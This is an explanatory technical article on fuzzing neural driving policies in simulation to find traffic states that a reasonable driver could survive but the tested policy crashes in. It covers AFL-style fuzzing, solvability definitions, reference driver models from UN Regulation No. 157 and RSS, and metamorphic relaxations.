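# Fuzzing driving policies to find safe traffic states that lead to unsafe actions

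## From crashing programs to crashing policies

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool, the fuzzer, generates many inputs, runs the software on each and saves the ones that make it fail. Barton Miller named the method in 1988 in a class project at the University of Wisconsin, where random inputs crashed between a quarter and a third of the UNIX utilities his team tried. Since 2021 researchers have also fuzzed driving policies. A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that picks a car's steering and acceleration from one moment to the next. The input is then a traffic situation instead of a file, and the failure is typically a collision. The failures that matter are those that start from a harmless situation, which a reasonable driver would have got through.

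### The fuzzing loop

Purely random inputs seldom get far into a program. An image viewer, say, looks at the first few bytes of a file and turns away anything that does not begin like an image, so a million random files may exercise the same few lines of code. Michał Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop* (AFL, a free fuzzer from 2013), got round this by keeping every input that reaches a little further than the others and building on it. AFL works in a loop:

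1. The user supplies one or more small valid files, ideally under a kilobyte each. These are the first seeds, and together they form the corpus, which AFL holds in a queue.
2. AFL takes the next seed and trims it for as long as the program's behaviour stays the same.
3. It mutates the seed many times over, for instance by flipping bits, overwriting bytes or deleting blocks.
4. It runs the program on each mutant. Small counters, which a modified compiler has inserted into the program beforehand, record the jumps that the run makes from one stretch of code to another.
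5. If a mutant causes a jump that no earlier input caused, AFL adds it to the queue as a new seed.
6. If the program dies from a fatal signal, such as the one for touching forbidden memory, AFL saves the mutant in a folder of crashes. Mutants that make the program time out go into a folder of hangs.

Step 5 gives the loop most of its power. A mutant that passes the viewer's check on image size has not exposed a bug, but later mutants can start from an input that already passes, and one of them may expose a bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes fuzzers in general as a few interchangeable functions, including ones that choose a seed, mutate it, run the program on the result, and decide whether to keep that result ("isInteresting"). A survey, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), gives much the same loop and adds a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a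 run has exposed a bug. AFL's oracle only checks whether the process died from a signal or ran out of time.

### Driving as a Markov decision process

A policy does not read one file and stop. It acts, the traffic responds, and it acts again. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, who present their tool as the first black-box fuzzer for policies of this kind, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, π⟩. ("Black-box" means that the tester sees what the policy does but not the network inside.) Suppose that a car stands at the kerb of a simulated street and its policy must choose an action ten times a second:

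- S is the set of states. The state sₜ is the traffic situation at step t: where the ego vehicle (the one the policy drives) and the other vehicles are, which way they point and how fast they move.
- A is the set of actions. Here an action aₜ is a steering angle together with an acceleration.
- T is the transition function, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The simulator moves the scene on by a tenth of a second.
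- R is the reward function, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ). It gives a positive number for progress along the route, and a negative one for a collision, a red light or speeding.
- π is the policy. π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s; a deterministic policy always takes the action with the highest probability.

A run starts in an initial state s₀ and repeats this exchange for M steps, producing a state sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₘ₋₁ and a cumulative reward. At ten steps per second, a run with M = 100 covers ten seconds of driving.

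Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, write T as a probability distribution over next states instead. This fits traffic better, since a car ahead may turn left or right. Either way the process has the Markov property,

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, …, S₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ),

which says that the present state carries everything from the past that bears on the next one. That is reasonable for the full traffic situation. It is shakier for what the policy receives, often just camera images: a cyclist who has gone behind a lorry is missing from the current picture but not from the street. Pang and colleagues use the word "state" both for the agent's observations and for the positions of all the vehicles. What a fuzzer changes is the positions.

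In reinforcement learning, the policy drives and collects rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected discounted sum Σ γᵗ⁻¹rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a penalty for a collision at step 100 counts for about 37% of its full value, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. No one has to label the right action for each state, but training can be slow. According to Pang and colleagues, one of the driving policies they tested takes 57 days to train.

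Imitation learning instead uses an expert's driving, recorded as a trajectory of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The learner either copies the expert's mapping from states to actions or tries to infer the reward the expert was pursuing. This helps when good driving is easier to demonstrate than to score. NVIDIA has used a closely related method for driving, plain supervised training on labelled actions. None of these methods produces a readable rule for what to do when, say, a fence is straight ahead, so a tester has to put the policy in that situation and observe what it does.

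### From files to traffic situations

Most parts of the fuzzing loop have a fairly direct translation.

| Fuzzing a program | Fuzzing a policy |
|---|---|
| Input file | Initial state s₀ |
| One execution of the program | One run of M steps |
| Fatal signal | Crash, as the test's rule defines it, usually a collision |
| Time-out | Failure to reach the destination in time, where the rule counts it |
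| New code coverage | A state sequence unlike the earlier ones |
| Energy of a seed (how often the fuzzer picks it) | Sensitivity of the total reward to a small change in s₀ |

Pang and colleagues draw the last two parallels themselves. Whether the time-out row applies depends on the test. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator common in this literature, they count collisions with vehicles or buildings, whereas *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) also counts a car that has not arrived within 200 steps, so a reported "crash" can be a car that only got stuck.

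The fuzzer changes only the initial state of a run. Changing the scene partway through would probably expose more failures, but it would also break the scene's continuity. If a van appears from nowhere four seconds into a run and the policy hits it, the crash is weak evidence about real driving. Pang and colleagues accept that they may miss some bugs in order to keep each run continuous.

Code coverage is the part of program fuzzing that carries over least well to driving policies. A neural network executes the same lines of code whatever its input, so tests cover all of them almost immediately. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs per network reached 100% code coverage on every network tested, including the driving networks. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units that the tests activate. On the driving networks, the same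 ten inputs reached only 2.5% to 3.9%, which leaves room for further tests to raise coverage, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) questions how meaningful the measure is. Testers of ordinary code assume that inputs covering the same part of the program either all fail or all pass. Adversarial inputs break that assumption because they differ only slightly from a harmless input yet flip the network's answer. For policies, neuron coverage is also limited because it requires access to the network's internals and scores inputs one at a time, whereas a policy's failure unfolds over many inputs. Policy testing has therefore moved to coverage of state sequences, where a run counts as new if the car and the traffic went through something that earlier runs did not.

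Other parts of program fuzzing have no real counterpart in policy fuzzing. An image viewer should handle any file without crashing, even a corrupted one, so a crash is always caused by a bug in the program. A collision, however, can be unavoidable if the test begins with a lorry a metre away and closing fast. Unlike AFL, a policy fuzzer therefore has to use only starting states from which some possible policy could avoid a collision.

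A tester also cannot count on repeating a result. CARLA randomly chooses which way other vehicles turn at an intersection, and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control this fully. The same initial state may therefore lead to a collision in one run but not in another.

Duplicate crashes are also harder to filter out for policies than for programs. AFL counts a program crash as unique only if its path through the code contains a jump that no earlier crash made. Kang and colleagues count two policy crashes as distinct if they differ in either the initial seed or the trajectory. Because positions vary continuously, nearly any two crashes will differ, so a long list of "unique" crashes may reflect few separate weaknesses in the policy.

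Each test also takes much longer in a driving simulator than in ordinary program fuzzing. AFL can start hundreds of processes a second, or millions in half a day. Kang and colleagues completed about 2,400 CARLA runs in 12 hours with the simplest method they tried, or one every 18 seconds. On MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, the same method completed about 627,000. At CARLA's pace, a clever rule for choosing the next test has to save more simulation time than it takes to compute.

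The simplest method is random testing, which draws each initial state from a fixed distribution and runs the policy from it. It ignores the results of earlier runs, so it serves as the baseline for judging whether a fuzzer's corpus and guidance help.

### Why one odd action is a poor sign of failure

Before fuzzers for policies existed, testers of neural networks mostly looked for inconsistent outputs. For example, they would show a driving network a street scene, then the same scene with artificial rain, and report an error if the steering differed noticeably. This check is easy to run because it needs no simulator and no collision. Pang and colleagues asked whether such errors are related to crashes.

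They began with a single run of a policy that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. Two seconds in, they overrode its steering, changing it from nearly straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5). A consistency check would have flagged the frame, but the policy corrected itself within the next few frames and drove on.

The larger experiment used 1,000 runs from randomly selected initial states, each lasting ten seconds, or 100 frames. In a random selection of frames Pang and colleagues forced the steering fully to the left or fully to the right, which rarely happens in normal driving. The share of runs that ended in a collision rose slowly with the share of frames they altered:

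| Decisions altered | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

When one frame was altered, a consistency check could have raised an alarm in every run, but none of those alarms would have correctly predicted a collision. Even when half of all decisions were replaced with full-lock steering, nearly nine in ten runs ended without a collision.

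From 5% upwards, the collision rate rises almost linearly, by roughly a quarter of a percentage point per forced frame. At that rate, 1,000 runs with a single forced frame would produce two or three collisions on average. Seeing none is not very surprising, so the 0% does not establish that one bad frame can never matter. The forced frames were also picked at random, so they were scattered through the run, left and right steering partly cancelled, and the policy had time to correct in between. Ten frames in a row at full lock would be a full second of swerving, and the experiment does not isolate that case. The results support only the narrower claim that isolated oddities in this policy's output were a very weak guide to whether it would crash.

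A consistency check can also miss a real failure. In one of the crashes that Pang and colleagues found, the ego vehicle starts at a standstill, touching nothing. The policy accelerates without steering, and five seconds later the car hits a fence. The check has no sudden swerve to flag. Driving straight ahead is an ordinary action, and it became wrong here only because the policy kept doing it.

The oracle has to check the final state of a run. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's description of a test, the tester sets the initial state, lets the policy act step by step, and passes the final state to the oracle. Pang and colleagues count an initial state as crash-triggering if any later state in the sequence is a crash state, which is equivalent when a collision stops the run. The tester has to simulate the whole drive to get one verdict, whereas a consistency check needs only a couple of passes through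 the network.

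## When a traffic state counts as safe in itself

To exclude unavoidable crashes, a tester has to decide how skilled a driver to use for comparison and determine what that driver could have done from the same starting state.

### Solvable states and avoidable failures

Assume for now that traffic is deterministic, so a policy always produces the same run from the same state. Let F(π, s) be 1 if policy π crashes during a run from state s, and 0 if it does not. Then:

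- State s is solvable if at least one possible policy π′ avoids a crash, so that F(π′, s) = 0.
- The tested policy π has an avoidable failure at s if s is solvable and F(π, s) = 1.

A failure counts as a bug of the policy if some way of steering and braking would have avoided it, even if nobody has built a policy π′ that drives that way.

Pang and colleagues use nearly the same condition for MDPFuzz. Besides a later crash, they require the initial state S₀ to be valid and solvable. A valid state is roughly one that could exist in the simulated world, and a solvable state is one from which an optimal policy π* never reaches a crash state. They argue that initial states in CARLA are solvable because the car starts at rest and the other vehicles will not drive into it, so it can always avoid a crash by stopping.

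If "optimal" means "earning the most reward", an optimal policy might accept a collision late in the run to make faster progress. The definition would then classify a state as unsafe even though a more cautious policy could avoid the crash. Counting a state as safe if at least one policy can avoid a crash from it fixes this problem.

A more general definition comes from AI planning, where an agent must reach a goal through a series of actions, each with a cost. In 2022 Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, proposed to score a policy from each state with a value function V(π, s) and to compare that with V*(s), the best value any policy could get from there. State s is a bug if the two differ. When the value is cost, a run that never reaches the goal costs infinity. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, write the same test as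 an inequality:

cost(π, s) > h*(s),

where h*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan from s. If no plan exists, both sides are infinite and the inequality fails, so an unsolvable state can never be a bug.

This definition covers wasteful behaviour as well as failure. Suppose the objective is to minimise driving time and the best route takes ten minutes. A policy that takes twelve has a bug with a gap of two minutes, and a policy that circles the block for ever has one with an infinite gap. This is too broad for crash testing, because a tester would find too many routes that are only slightly slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore allow the test to use a different objective from the one the policy was trained on. The value can be 1 for a run that avoids a named failure and 0 for one that does not, which matches the avoidable failure defined above. They argue that a car must avoid failure,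 whereas nobody can expect a learned policy to find the quickest route every time. They also note that earlier work on testing policies had checked only that the policy failed, and not that another could have succeeded.

All these definitions apply to a whole run rather than a single action. Steinmetz and colleagues show that calling a state a bug only when the action chosen there is wrong is too weak, because a policy can fail without making any single wrong decision. Translated to driving, their counterexample has two neighbouring junctions joined by a road, each with its own exit to the destination. When only arrival matters, driving from one junction to the other is a good choice, since the other exit works too. But a policy that makes this choice at both junctions drives back and forth and never arrives.

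### A stationary car at 30 m/s

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a van at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The van moves out of the lane, and behind it a stationary car comes into view. The run starts at that moment. If the ego vehicle brakes in a straight line at b = 8 m/s² after a delay of t seconds, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2b).

A perfect driver, with no delay, needs 900/16 = 56.25 m. A driver with a reaction time of 0.75 s covers another 22.5 m before braking and needs 78.75 m. The policy under test brakes only after 1.5 s and needs 101.25 m. The starting gap then decides who crashes:

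| Starting gap | Perfect driver | Driver with 0.75 s reaction | Tested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 56.25 m | Crashes | Crashes | Crashes |
| 56.25 to 78.75 m | Stops | Crashes | Crashes |
| 78.75 to 101.25 m | Stops | Stops | Crashes |
| Over 101.25 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Only gaps from 78.75 to 101.25 m are safe for a reasonable driver but unsafe under this policy. The width of that band, 22.5 m, is the speed multiplied by the difference in reaction time. Stronger or weaker brakes would shift the band without changing its width, as long as both drivers have the same brakes.

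For the same policy, the hit rate (the share of runs that end in a counted crash) depends heavily on which crashes count. If a tester drew starting gaps evenly between 0 and 150 m, the policy would crash in 67.5% of runs. The hit rate would be 30% if the tester counted only crashes that a perfect driver would have avoided, and 15% if the tester counted only those that the 0.75 s driver would have avoided.

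The example also shows the difference between the state where a failure can first be counted and the decision that makes it inevitable. Starting 90 m away, the policy does nothing for 1.5 s, begins to brake with 45 m left and hits the stationary car at about 13 m/s. Doing nothing in the first second was harmless, because a perfect driver could also have waited that long and still stopped in time. At ten decisions a second, the last chance to brake in time comes at 1.1 s, when the gap is 57 m. By the next decision the gap is 54 m, and even full braking can't prevent the collision.

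*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) calls such a decision a fault: the state is safe, but the chosen action can lead to one that is not. Every earlier state in this run is a bug, because the crash can still be avoided from there, but the fault is the decision at 1.1 s, a distinction that matters for retraining the policy.

"Perfect" has so far meant perfect braking, but the driver can also steer if the next lane is free. Moving 2.5 m sideways at a constant acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.1 s, or 34 m of road at this speed. This estimate is crude because the car must also straighten up again, but steering makes some gaps well below 56.25 m solvable. Whether a state is solvable therefore depends on which actions the tester allows, and a tester who considers only braking will excuse some crashes that a swerve would have prevented.

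### How good the other driver has to be

A traffic state can be "safe" in three senses. In the weakest, nothing is colliding at the start, so a car travelling at 30 m/s only 10 m behind a stationary lorry counts as safe. Solvability is stricter and requires that an optimal policy could still avoid the crash. The strictest sense requires that a reasonable driver could avoid it, and is the only one that excludes states where avoiding the crash takes perfect reflexes. It also requires figures for what a reasonable driver can do, which regulators and manufacturers have tried to supply.

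Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". An annex represents this driver with two computer models. One of them, often called the careful and competent human driver model, does nothing until it identifies danger and then brakes fully. It can avoid hitting a vehicle two seconds ahead that brakes at up to 1 g.

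The other model, known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates. When a car moves in from the next lane, the model first checks whether that car is ahead, slower, and on course to reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has gone past. It then compares the actual gap with two distances. For a stationary obstacle these are, in the simplest of its formulas:

- d_unsafe = vτ + v²/(2 × 6), the distance needed when braking as hard as the model allows;
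- d_safe = vτ + v²/(2 × 4) + 2, the distance needed when braking comfortably and stopping 2 m short.

The reaction time τ is 0.75 s, hard braking is 6 m/s² and comfortable braking is 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, the two distances are 97.5 m and 137 m. Between them, danger is a matter of degree, which is why the model is called "fuzzy", and the model brakes harder as the gap shrinks. It starts braking 0.75 s after it detects the risk. Braking then builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so reaching full force takes nearly another half second. If the model still collides, the scenario counts as unpreventable under the regulation. Otherwise it is preventable, and the automated car has to avoid the collision too.

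In the example above, this driver needs about 105 m to stop. That is more than the 101.25 m that the sluggish policy needs, so the policy has no bug by this standard. The policy still reacts slowly, but its car brakes at 8 m/s², while the reference driver's brakes at only 6 m/s². If the tested car had the same brakes as the reference driver's, the policy would need about 127 m, and the 22.5 m band would reappear between 105 and 127 m. A tester looking for weaknesses in the policy should therefore put the reference driver in the same car. A regulator might reasonably not do this, since other road users benefit from good brakes as much as from quick reactions.

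Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, approaches the matter from the other end. Instead of simulating a driver in trouble, it sets a distance that a car should keep so as never to get into trouble. Behind a stationary obstacle the rule is

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b).

Here ρ is the response time, and the car may accelerate at rate a until the response begins. The user chooses all the parameters. With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², the distance is 85.1 m. With gentler braking of b = 4 m/s², it is 147 m. A state that satisfies the rule is solvable whenever the assumptions hold, but many solvable states don't satisfy it.

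For the same policy and the same stationary car, the yardsticks give these results:

| Yardstick | Gap required | Starting gaps at which the policy's crash counts |
|---|---|---|
| No collision at the start | Above 0 m | Up to 101.25 m |
| Perfect braking at 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | 56.25 to 101.25 m |
| 0.75 s reaction, 8 m/s² | 78.75 m | 78.75 to 101.25 m |
| RSS, 0.75 s response, 8 m/s² | 85.1 m | 85.1 to 101.25 m |
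| Fuzzy Safety Model, 6 m/s² | About 105 m | None |

I doubt that the regulation's models drive like careful people. Researchers replayed 38 near-crashes from ordinary American traffic, all caused by another car cutting in, with each of the two models in the driver's place. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and crashed in three cases where they had not. The models also disagree with each other. In another set of simulated cut-ins, the full-braking model crashed more than twice as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model. A crash from the same traffic state can therefore count as preventable under one of the annex's models and unpreventable under the other. For a fuzzer, I would not treat either model's verdict as final, though a fixed, published driver model is still much better than a tester's guess about what is reasonable.

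The numbers in Regulation No. 157 may also come to apply to fewer systems. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would take lane-keeping systems approved under No. 185 out of No. 157 altogether. Supplement 4 to No. 157's 01 series, already adopted, mainly concerns terminology and lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). No. 185 keeps the human benchmark, requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). It is less settled how manufacturers should work out that level. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain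 its own method, which could be a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours.

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, concerns crashes that are reasonably foreseeable as well as preventable. "Preventable" again means that a careful driver would avoid the crash. "Foreseeable" limits how strange the traffic may be, a limit that a fuzzer can easily exceed, and judging it takes data about real roads. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* includes results on how well its scenarios cover disturbances caused by vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A stationary car on a motorway is foreseeable, because cars break down. Five cars parked nose to tail across all the lanes might be avoidable from 200 m, but a manufacturer would learn little from that scene about the roads its cars will use. MDPFuzz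 keeps its changes to each scene small and leaves out impossible ones, but it does not estimate how often a scene would occur, so it has no comparable filter for foreseeability.

### Random traffic

In random traffic such as CARLA's, F(π, s) no longer has a single value.

Jain and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst outcome. They define V(π, s) as 1 if s is already a crash, 0 if the run has safely reached its goal, and otherwise the largest value among all possible next states. A state is safe if some policy keeps this value at 0 whatever the traffic does. In their driving example, the policy is at fault if it accelerates towards a wall, but not if an object hits the car in one possible outcome.

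Judging a traffic state by its worst case makes it harder for the state to count as safe, so fewer of the policy's crashes count as bugs. For example, in one run out of a hundred, a neighbouring car might swerve in too late for anyone to avoid it. The best possible policy would then crash in 1% of runs, while the tested policy might crash in 10% because it also mishandles an ordinary lane change. Under the worst-case rule both policies score 1 and there is no bug, although the tested policy crashes ten times as often. In dense traffic, where some freak manoeuvre is nearly always possible, this rule could miss almost every bug.

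For driving it makes more sense to compare probabilities. Let p(π, s) be the probability that π crashes from s, and p*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. The failure is avoidable, at least in part, if p(π, s) is greater than p*(s). A tester can also set a tolerable risk ε and count s as a bug when

p*(s) ≤ ε < p(π, s).

The framework of Steinmetz and colleagues covers bounds of this kind. The state above is a bug if ε is 5%, but not if ε is 0.5%, because even the best policy cannot meet that bound.

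Comparing crash probabilities has two drawbacks. First, it can take many runs. Distinguishing a 10% crash rate from a 1% rate takes perhaps a hundred runs of each policy, but distinguishing 10% from 9% by two standard errors takes about 7,000 runs of each. At 18 seconds per CARLA run, the time Kang and colleagues' simplest method needed, that is 35 hours per policy. Second, crash rates can show that a policy has a bug in a given state, but not which crashes the bug caused. With rates of 10% and 1%, about one of the ten crashes expected in a hundred runs was unavoidable, but the comparison does not identify which one.

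Replaying the exact traffic of a crash to look for actions that would have prevented it can show whether the car could have escaped, but not whether any driver could have known how to. The replacement driver has knowledge of the future. Suppose an oncoming car is about to swerve left or right with equal probability, it is too late to brake, and the ego vehicle can escape only by going the opposite way. In a replay, the direction of the swerve is known, so there is always an escape, but every policy that has to choose before the swerve crashes in half the runs.

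### What the car cannot see

A similar problem arises with space, because the simulator has every vehicle's position but the CARLA policies that Pang and colleagues tested receive only camera images. Jain and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the policy observes the full state.

Suppose the van example starts while the van still hides the stationary car. A driver who could see everything would brake at once. A policy that relies on a camera sees only the back of the van, and because the image would be the same if the road beyond were empty, it has to act the same way in both cases. The state can therefore be solvable for the all-seeing driver even though a camera-based policy that fails in it has made no identifiable mistake.

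Restricting π′ to policies that use only the tested policy's inputs is not quite enough. A policy that brakes whenever the camera shows a van meets this restriction and avoids this crash, but it would be useless on a motorway and probably dangerous to the traffic behind. The replacement policy must therefore drive acceptably in *all* the situations that look alike, so the definition again relies on the idea of a reasonable driver.

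When a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary object, Regulation No. 157 does not let the Fuzzy Safety Model start its reaction time until the centre of the departing vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane. If the van drifts out at 1 m/s, that takes 0.375 s, and the ego vehicle covers another 11.25 m. From the moment the van starts to move, the driver with a 0.75 s reaction time and 8 m/s² braking now needs 90 m to stop instead of 78.75 m. If the tested policy still brakes 1.5 s after that moment, the range of distances where its failures count shrinks by half, to between 90 and 101.25 m.

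Fog is a harder case, because a careful driver would have slowed down before entering it. With 50 m of visibility, the same driver can stop for a stationary car only from about 23 m/s or less. If a test starts the policy in this fog at 30 m/s and it hits a stationary car that came into view at 50 m, the crash is the fault of whoever chose the starting speed. The same crash would be an avoidable failure by the policy if it had started in clear air and then driven into the fog at 30 m/s.

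## Deciding whether the policy or the situation is at fault

Testers can rule out an unfair starting speed, such as 30 m/s in fog, by starting every run at a standstill. Pang and colleagues do this in CARLA, and their claim that every crash they found was avoidable is based largely on it. Other testers allow a wider range of starting states and, after each crash, look for evidence that different driving would have prevented it.

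### Starting every run at rest

MDPFuzz shifts the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles in a CARLA scene, including the ego vehicle, by small random amounts. CARLA then checks the new scene and rejects it if it is abnormal. The argument that the ego vehicle can always escape by stopping applies to every test state and needs no extra simulation.

Pang and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that no other vehicle will drive into the parked car, and a check of the starting scene cannot establish that. Such a check can detect overlapping cars, but it cannot be used to predict what a car two metres away, pointing at the ego vehicle, will do over the next ten seconds. Kang and colleagues are more cautious about CARLA. They describe each test by 66 numbers and consider it impractical to verify every combination directly, because the feasibility of the task depends on too many implicit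 constraints.

The tester could check the premise by rerunning each crash from the same start with the brakes on throughout and seeing whether anything hits the car. Pang and colleagues don't describe any such reruns in their paper. In an average 12-hour campaign against the reinforcement-learning policy, they tried about 3,477 mutations and found about 162 crashes, so the reruns would have added less than 5% to the work.

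A parked car is also an odd standard of good driving, because standing still is a perfect policy if only collisions count. Kang and colleagues also count late arrival as a failure. Under their rule, standing still always fails, so the tester needs some other proof that the route is drivable.

Starting at rest does have one real advantage: whatever speed the car reaches later in the run, the policy chose it.

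In return, the tester cannot test most high-speed emergencies. For example, a test cannot start with the policy's car travelling at 30 m/s and a stationary car 90 m ahead. Accelerating from rest to 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds, and the reinforcement-learning policy's runs have ended by then.

Other tasks need other restrictions. For BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, Pang and colleagues keep the first 20 frames of ground flat and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles. For ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from each other, they cap the speed of every aircraft at 1,100 feet per second. They also state that they use no unsolvable starts, but the cap alone does not ensure this. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close about 670 m every second, so if they start 2 km apart, they have about three seconds before they collide. When a restriction has such a gap,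 unavoidable crashes enter the results and look the same as avoidable ones.

### A second policy in the same traffic

Kang and colleagues instead check each crash individually. They run a second, independently trained policy from the same initial state and count the crash only if that policy completes the task. In CARLA, the tested policy is Roach, which failed in 7.2% of random tests, and the reference policy is CaRL, which failed in 2.5%. Their reference policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker did not fail in any random tests.

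In deterministic traffic, if CaRL avoids a crash from the same state, that state is solvable and Roach's crash was an avoidable failure. One success is enough to show this, even if CaRL drives badly elsewhere, so the tester does not need to know what a perfect driver would have done.

If both policies fail, the state may be unsolvable, or it may be solvable but too hard for either of them. Kang and colleagues discard the crash in both cases, so their method can miss bugs, but it cannot report false ones as long as the traffic is deterministic. UN Regulation No. 157 instead treats a collision as unavoidable if its driver model also collides. This is defensible as a legal standard, because the regulator has decided how good the driver has to be, but it is very weak evidence about what was physically possible.

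This rule discards an uncertain share of crashes, and no one knows how many of those were avoidable and therefore real bugs. If CaRL failed only where Roach also fails, the rule would discard 2.5 of every 7.2 crashes in random tests, or about 35%. If the two failed independently, it would discard 2.5%. In the random-testing campaign, 6.6% of runs ended in a counted crash, compared with Roach's raw failure rate of 7.2%, which suggests that the rule removed about one crash in twelve. But the 7.2% comes from 1,000 runs and has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

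A fuzzer probably makes the loss larger, because it moves towards states where Roach does badly. Some of those states will be hard for any driver, so CaRL should fail there more often than in random traffic. The check therefore discards the most states where driving is hardest. It also hides any weakness that the two policies share. If neither met a cyclist on the wrong side of the road during training, both may hit one, and the check would then remove that crash from the results.

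Using several reference policies would help, because a tester could count the crash as a bug in the tested policy if any of them avoids it. In deterministic traffic, this adds no false bugs. For a fair comparison, the references must still have the same brakes as the tested policy and no better view of the traffic.

### Harder and easier versions of a state

For many tasks there is no good second policy. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) presents π-fuzz, a tool that uses the tested policy as its own reference. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a 1998 method for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Earlier work on driving applied this to single actions, with rules such as "slow down by 25% if it rains", while π-fuzz applies it to the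 outcome of a whole run.

The paper's example is a car on a two-lane highway. State s contains the car and some traffic, and state t is the same scene with less traffic. Any moves that get the car safely through s will also get it safely through t. So if the tested policy gets through s but crashes in t, it has failed to find a safe way through t that must exist.

In general, state t *relaxes* state s if for every policy πₛ there is a policy πₜ that succeeds from t under every random seed for which πₛ succeeds from s. (A random seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, so that the same run can happen again. It has nothing to do with the seeds in a fuzzer's corpus.) With p for a policy's crash probability and p* for the lowest that any policy can achieve, this gives p*(t) ≤ p*(s). Suppose the tested policy π crashes more often from t than from s. Then

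p*(t) ≤ p*(s) ≤ p(π, s) < p(π, t),

so some policy does better from t than π does, and t is a bug. The tester never has to calculate p*, which would take an optimal driver.

What π-fuzz does next depends on how the policy fares in the test state:

- If the policy crashes, π-fuzz makes a slightly harder version of the state, for example by adding an obstacle, and runs the policy there with the same random seed. It tries up to 500 such versions. One success is enough to show that the original crash was avoidable.
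- If the policy survives, π-fuzz tries up to 500 slightly easier versions. Every crash among them is a separate bug.

Each version differs from the test state by one small change, because large changes rarely produce a useful pair. A policy that drives safely in dense traffic will usually do so on an empty road too, and one that crashes in light traffic is unlikely to avoid a crash in dense traffic.

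Eniser and colleagues tried this on three simple two-dimensional games with fixed or moving obstacles, including the highway, and report thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies. Runs in these games are short, but a run in CARLA takes 18 seconds, so 500 comparisons would take two and a half hours for a single test state. A tester using CARLA could realistically run only a few.

Comparing a policy with itself works well for skills that depend on the surrounding traffic. Suppose a slow van keeps the ego vehicle at 40 km/h through a bend. Without the van, the policy takes the bend at 80 km/h and leaves the road. The policy's own run behind the van shows that the bend was drivable.

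π-fuzz finds no bugs in a policy that crashes everywhere, because it has no surviving run to compare against. The bug count may therefore rise as a policy improves from hopeless to mediocre. This makes a low count a poor measure of how well a policy drives unless its raw crash rate is also known.

#### When less traffic is harder

Eniser and colleagues point out that such relaxations require very little knowledge of the task, since removing an obstacle leaves one fewer to avoid. That holds when obstacles move along fixed paths, but drivers in traffic react to each other, so removing a car can make a state harder to handle.

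Suppose a patient driver waits in a side road for the ego vehicle to pass, with an impatient driver right behind. The patient driver blocks the impatient one, so the ego vehicle passes safely. Without the patient driver's car, the impatient driver pulls out when the ego vehicle is too close to stop or steer around. Removing a car has made a solvable state unsolvable, yet π-fuzz would record the crash as a bug. Copying the ego vehicle's moves from the state with more traffic works only if the remaining traffic also repeats its moves.

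Removing a car may change the behavior even of vehicles that don't react to its absence. If the simulator assigns random numbers to the vehicles one after another, removing the third vehicle changes the numbers that all the later ones receive, so the same random seed produces different traffic.

A lower speed is not always safer. It shortens the stopping distance, so it usually helps when the danger is ahead. But suppose the ego vehicle is crossing the path of a lorry that will arrive in one second and cannot stop. The ego vehicle needs another 6 m to get clear and can accelerate at 3 m/s². It gets clear in 0.55 s if it starts at 10 m/s, but needs 1.24 s if it starts at 3 m/s, so the lorry hits it. Slowing the other vehicles can also increase the danger, because a slower car in front leaves the ego vehicle less time to brake.

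In reactive traffic, a tester using relaxations can avoid some of these errors by removing only vehicles that no others respond to, such as the last car in a lane, and by checking that the remaining vehicles still follow the same paths. If they don't, the tester needs separate proof that a driver can get through the easier state safely.

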